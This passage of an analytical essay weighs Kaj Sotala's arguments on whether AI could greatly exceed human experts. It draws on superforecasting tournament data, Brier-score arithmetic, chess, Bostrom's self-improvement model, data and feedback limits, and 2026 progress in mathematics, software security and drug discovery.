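where fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) gives the example of a 75 percent forecast that comes true, which scores 0.125. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.5 when there are two possible outcomes.

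Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other forecasters, and had improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. The first-year figures come from a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, but the 0.07 comes from Mellers and colleagues and means something else. It is the superforecasters' average in the *last week* before a question closed. These are the second-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

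| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Everyone's forecasts became more accurate as the outcome approached, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 does not show that superforecasters improved from one year to the next. The table still supports Sotala's broader point, because superforecasters were already about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last. Sotala adds that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away better than other participants predicted events 100 days away.

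Luck can't explain this, because if the superforecasters had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. They didn't, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the same was true two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. There is much less evidence for the more famous claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. Sotala traces it to a newspaper column that quoted an unnamed participant, and the intelligence services have neither confirmed nor denied it.

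It's less clear that the superforecasters succeeded by running larger simulations. Sotala credits them with weighing many possible causes, but argues that they cannot have considered vastly more factors than other people did, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on all their forecasts. He concludes that a modest increase in the number of factors may bring a large gain in accuracy. The gain may also have come from updating their forecasts more often. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while other individuals made 1.4 and members of ordinary teams 1.6. Failure to update was a serious weakness in the tournament. When people declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

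A machine could reconsider every forecast every hour, so the tournament is better evidence that a machine could beat people through persistence than through larger simulations. More detail can even do harm, as it did in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' artificial weather system.

The tournament also gives some support to parallel attention, because teams did better than individuals. Sotala puts the second-year gain at 0.02 to 0.08, but that was the gain in the first week. By the last week it was 0.08 to 0.10, so his case is slightly stronger than he thought. He suggests that people gained less from working in teams than they might have because every member had to read much of the same material and could share what they knew only as fast as they could write and read.

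Political forecasting is a good place to test whether AI can succeed where human experts have little to go on. For the test to be fair, the AI and the superforecasters should answer the same questions in the same week, because the difference between a superforecaster's forecasts in the first and last weeks is nearly as large as the difference between a superforecaster and an untrained person. The events must also happen after the AI's training data ends, or it may remember the answer.

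### Necessary, sufficient or neither

If a system cannot reach expert level without human-like representations, it would have to learn them under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein described for people, which are stable cues and good feedback. Like people, it would do badly where these are missing. But those conditions would not limit it to human-level performance. A chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns because that is what a person can learn in the time available. A machine could learn millions of the same kind from more games than anyone could play, and apply them without getting tired.

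Sotala instead relies on the possibility that human-like representations are sufficient for superhuman performance, whether or not they are necessary. In that case, the study of human experts gives a lower bound on machine performance. A machine could do at least as well as an expert who never tired or forgot anything and could work on many parts of a problem at once. Other representations might raise its performance further, for example by letting it combine more weak cues than a person could keep track of.

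This lower bound applies to what a machine *could* do, and a particular system may fall below it. KataGo, for instance, seems to lack a reliable version of the ordinary concept that would have let it counter the ring strategy.

If human-like representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for expert-level performance, we can learn little from human expertise about how capable a superintelligent system could become. The young Kahneman assessed officer candidates badly, and a thousand copies of him would have worked faster but no more accurately. To estimate how well a machine could do the job, we would have to study the task itself to find out how well the available data can predict who becomes a good officer, and how much computation that prediction takes.

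The answer can differ by field. The human concepts that appeared in AlphaZero seem very useful for chess, but those people use to select officers may not be worth copying.

### Validity depends on the observer

A field may seem unpredictable only because its experts lack useful cues. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasting, which he takes from Shanteau. Forecasters once had almost no objective cues and relied mostly on guesswork and intuition. Modern meteorological theory then gave them cues that worked, which let them use the predictability the atmosphere already had.

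The Brier score makes this precise. Suppose that it rains on 75 percent of days in a certain season, and a forecaster has no cue to tell one day from another. The best the forecaster can do is to say "75 percent" every day. When an event has probability q, the lowest average score that anyone can expect is

2q(1 − q)

which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Now suppose that a new theory separates the days into two groups. On two thirds of the days the chance of rain is 95 percent, and on the rest it is 35 percent. It still rains on 75 percent of days overall, but the lowest expected score has fallen to

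⅔ × 0.095 + ⅓ × 0.455 ≈ 0.215

So a field can have low validity for people but higher validity for a machine that finds a cue they have missed. For example, a neural network found signs of a patient's sex in photographs of the retina that people had not noticed. Sotala thinks individual people's behaviour may become much more predictable in the same way, since fairly crude methods already infer a good deal about people from their Facebook Likes.

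Some information may be out of reach for any observer. Kahneman and Klein ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been different, but nobody can work out how. A cue can also lose its value when others find it, as happens with share prices. Sotala leaves open how other AI systems would affect the first superintelligent one, though he expects many capable specialised systems to exist by then. If rival systems can use the same cues, having better representations than people may not give a system an advantage.

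### Limits to prediction

AI researchers Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala answers, argue that beyond some point extra intelligence brings little benefit because the world is too unpredictable. The number of possibilities grows exponentially the further ahead one looks. If each event in a chain can turn out in three ways, ten events can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. A machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power could examine every possibility for only about six more events.

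Measurement errors have a similar effect. If a small error doubles every two days, measuring twice as precisely makes a weather forecast useful for two more days, and making it useful for 20 more days takes about a thousand times the precision. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so the limit is even stricter.

A sensible forecast can score badly when the outcome depends on what one person does, as an example from Mellers and colleagues shows. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, in line with how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question,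 worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. The size of the birth canal, the energy that a brain needs and the speed of nerve signals all constrain human intelligence, and none of these depends on how predictable the world is. It would be a strange coincidence if they happened to stop human intelligence right at the point where more of it would no longer help. Mellers and colleagues likewise write that nobody knows how much better political forecasts could become.

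Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young people, which found that ability made a difference even within the top 1 percent. Three percent of the top quarter of this group later got tenure at one of the 50 best American universities, compared with 0.4 percent of the bottom quarter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people compete for a fixed number of posts, a slight advantage in ability can produce a large difference in success. The study shows that more ability continued to help people succeed, but it provides little evidence of how much better anyone's predictions became.

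His more convincing reply is that a capable system does not need to see far ahead. He agrees that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for everything, but a chess player can't work out a winning plan from the first move either, and wins by responding to each new position better than the opponent. Someone who can revise a plan after every event needs a reliable forecast only as far as the next revision. Tetlock and Gardner make a related point about rare shocks. Nobody in their project could have been expected to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once the attacks had happened, it was much easier to predict that the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action.

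But frequent revision doesn't help with decisions that can't be reversed, such as where to build a dam, or with those whose effects take decades to appear.

### Does agreeing about chess mean playing equally well?

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, yet it arrived at much of what people already believed about the game, including roughly the same values for the pieces. This reasonably suggests that superhuman skill is far from omnipotence, but players who share most of their concepts can still differ greatly in strength.

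Suppose that one player makes a losing mistake on 2 percent of moves and another on 0.5 percent, and that a game lasts 60 moves each. For most moves, both players choose equally well. In fact, neither goes wrong in about 97.5 percent of positions, so anyone comparing their choices would find them nearly identical. But the chance of getting through a whole game without a losing mistake is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30 percent for the first player

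0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 74 percent for the second

A difference that is hard to see in single moves decides many games. The figures are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, but such differences also decide outcomes wherever success requires a long run of good decisions.

The chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied lost most of its strength with shuffled starting positions, although probes could still find human concepts in it only somewhat less well. This is some evidence that similar concepts can accompany hugely different levels of strength. AlphaZero's advantage over grandmasters also seems to come partly from combining familiar ideas in new ways.

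How far a machine can surpass human experts depends mostly on how much room for improvement the task leaves. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves can always draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess leaves far more room, and so presumably do science and politics. AlphaZero's agreement with human theory is good evidence that experts had found real regularities in chess, but it gives little indication of how much of the game they had yet to master.

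### Can a system improve without new data?

Some sceptics think that data will hold a superintelligence back more than the limits of prediction will. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that an AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate. In Bostrom's model,

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls *recalcitrance*. As the system gets more intelligent, it can put more effort into improving itself. If the resistance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall considers what happens if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that resistance grows in proportion to intelligence. Growth then settles at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

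To find out which is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which nearly every other skill requires. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule works out how probable a hypothesis H is, given the data D, from

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

A system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior beliefs, P(H), but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without evidence. It can also get better data, which has no fixed limit. But it can't get new data just by thinking, because it has to interact with whatever it is studying. Bill Hibbard, another critic whom Sotala answers, adds that interaction takes time.

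Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and it has two gaps. First, the ceiling may be too far away to matter. Perfect Bayesian calculation is far beyond any computer for most real problems, so a system might improve its approximations for a very long time before reaching the limit. Second, steady growth could still be fast. The model has no units, so the steady rate could be a small improvement every decade or an enormous one every week.

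Sotala replies to Hibbard that a learner can get feedback from records. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover the next move of a grandmaster's game, predict it, and then check their answer. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, scientific papers and online discussions, and could study a vast number of them in parallel. Language models, which are trained mainly by predicting the next piece of existing text, have since shown how much a system can learn this way.

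But a system can't learn everything from records. The climate model ACE2-ERA5 did not learn to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, and a thousand more records of the same years would not have helped. Someone has to run an experiment, find a case where the two vary separately, or already have a theory that distinguishes them. Similarly, records of people show how they responded to past events, but not how they would respond to an AI trying something new.

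Sotala also expected AI might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". People with larger working memories tend to learn faster, so he thought a machine with a better equivalent might learn more from each example. Most evidence so far is against this, since both language models and game-playing networks have needed far more experience than people do. Training networks on human judgements of similarity did help them learn new categories from one picture, so the gap can narrow once a system has good representations. But machines have mostly become superhuman by using more data than people can, which isn't possible in fields where little data exists.

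Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treat learning speed as one of ten hurdles to transformative AGI, which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate a 60 percent chance of clearing the first hurdle, inventing suitable algorithms, and if that happens, a 40 percent chance that AI will learn faster than people. Many skills take people years to learn because each attempt depends on feedback from the one before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that AI will need new kinds of simulation or parallel training to learn them faster. Multiplying their estimates for all ten hurdles gives a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

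That figure is about how soon AI will do most of the world's work, so it is not evidence that intelligence has a low ceiling. A very capable system could exist long before then. If we assume that AI is certain to learn faster than people and keep Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other estimates, the figure rises only to 1 percent. Their lowest estimate, 16 percent, is for the cost of running the AI, and other hurdles include robots, chip factories, regulation and war. They even allow for AI that is superhuman but too expensive to change the economy.

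### Which fields should AI master first?

If feedback limits learning, AI should first master the fields where it can check its work quickly. A system that can test an idea in ten minutes can test about 210,000 ideas in four years, one after another, using each result to improve the next idea. If a test takes four years, the system gets only one round of feedback in that time. Running a thousand tests in parallel gives it more data, but it still has to wait four years before it can use the results to design the next round.

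In 2017, Sotala named mathematics and software security as fields that an AI could master largely without interacting with the outside world. He expected physics to need new experiments. Theorem-proving programs at the time could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth trying, and he thought that machine learning could supply the intuition they lacked.

Events in 2026 fit this prediction well. AI systems have proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Lean can check their proofs without a mathematician having to understand them first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

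Repairs have gone more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A program can often confirm a flaw by itself, but a repair usually has to wait for other people to review and accept it. The speed of feedback therefore varies between tasks even within one field.

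Medicine has some of the slowest feedback. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that the company had found with AI. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A better model might have chosen a better drug, but it would still take a year to learn how patients are doing after a year of treatment. Diagnosis can be tested faster because hospitals already have the answers to many past cases. This may be one reason AI has overtaken generalist physicians on difficult written cases while its drugs are still in trials.

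The order also depends on what people have recorded. Weather forecasting is not a closed world like mathematics, and an AI can't rerun the atmosphere to test an idea. But with reconstructed records of past weather, a model could forecast any day in them and check the result immediately. Good records can therefore give a machine fast feedback even in fields where people get it slowly.

Progress in the fast fields might speed up the slow ones. Sotala thought that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could design more efficient algorithms, run larger simulations on the same hardware and so become much more capable in the real world. Some of this may happen, but a mathematical breakthrough may not bring a practical one. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM, for example, was a theoretical breakthrough but would save very little work in practice. A faster simulation of a drug in the body also helps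 only if it is accurate, which researchers have to check by comparing it with real patients.

Sotala thought that a very rapid rise in capability was possible if an AI at roughly human level needed only larger simulations and more streams of attention, and less likely if it needed new ideas. He did not claim to know which it would need, but he concluded that nobody could rule out the rapid rise.
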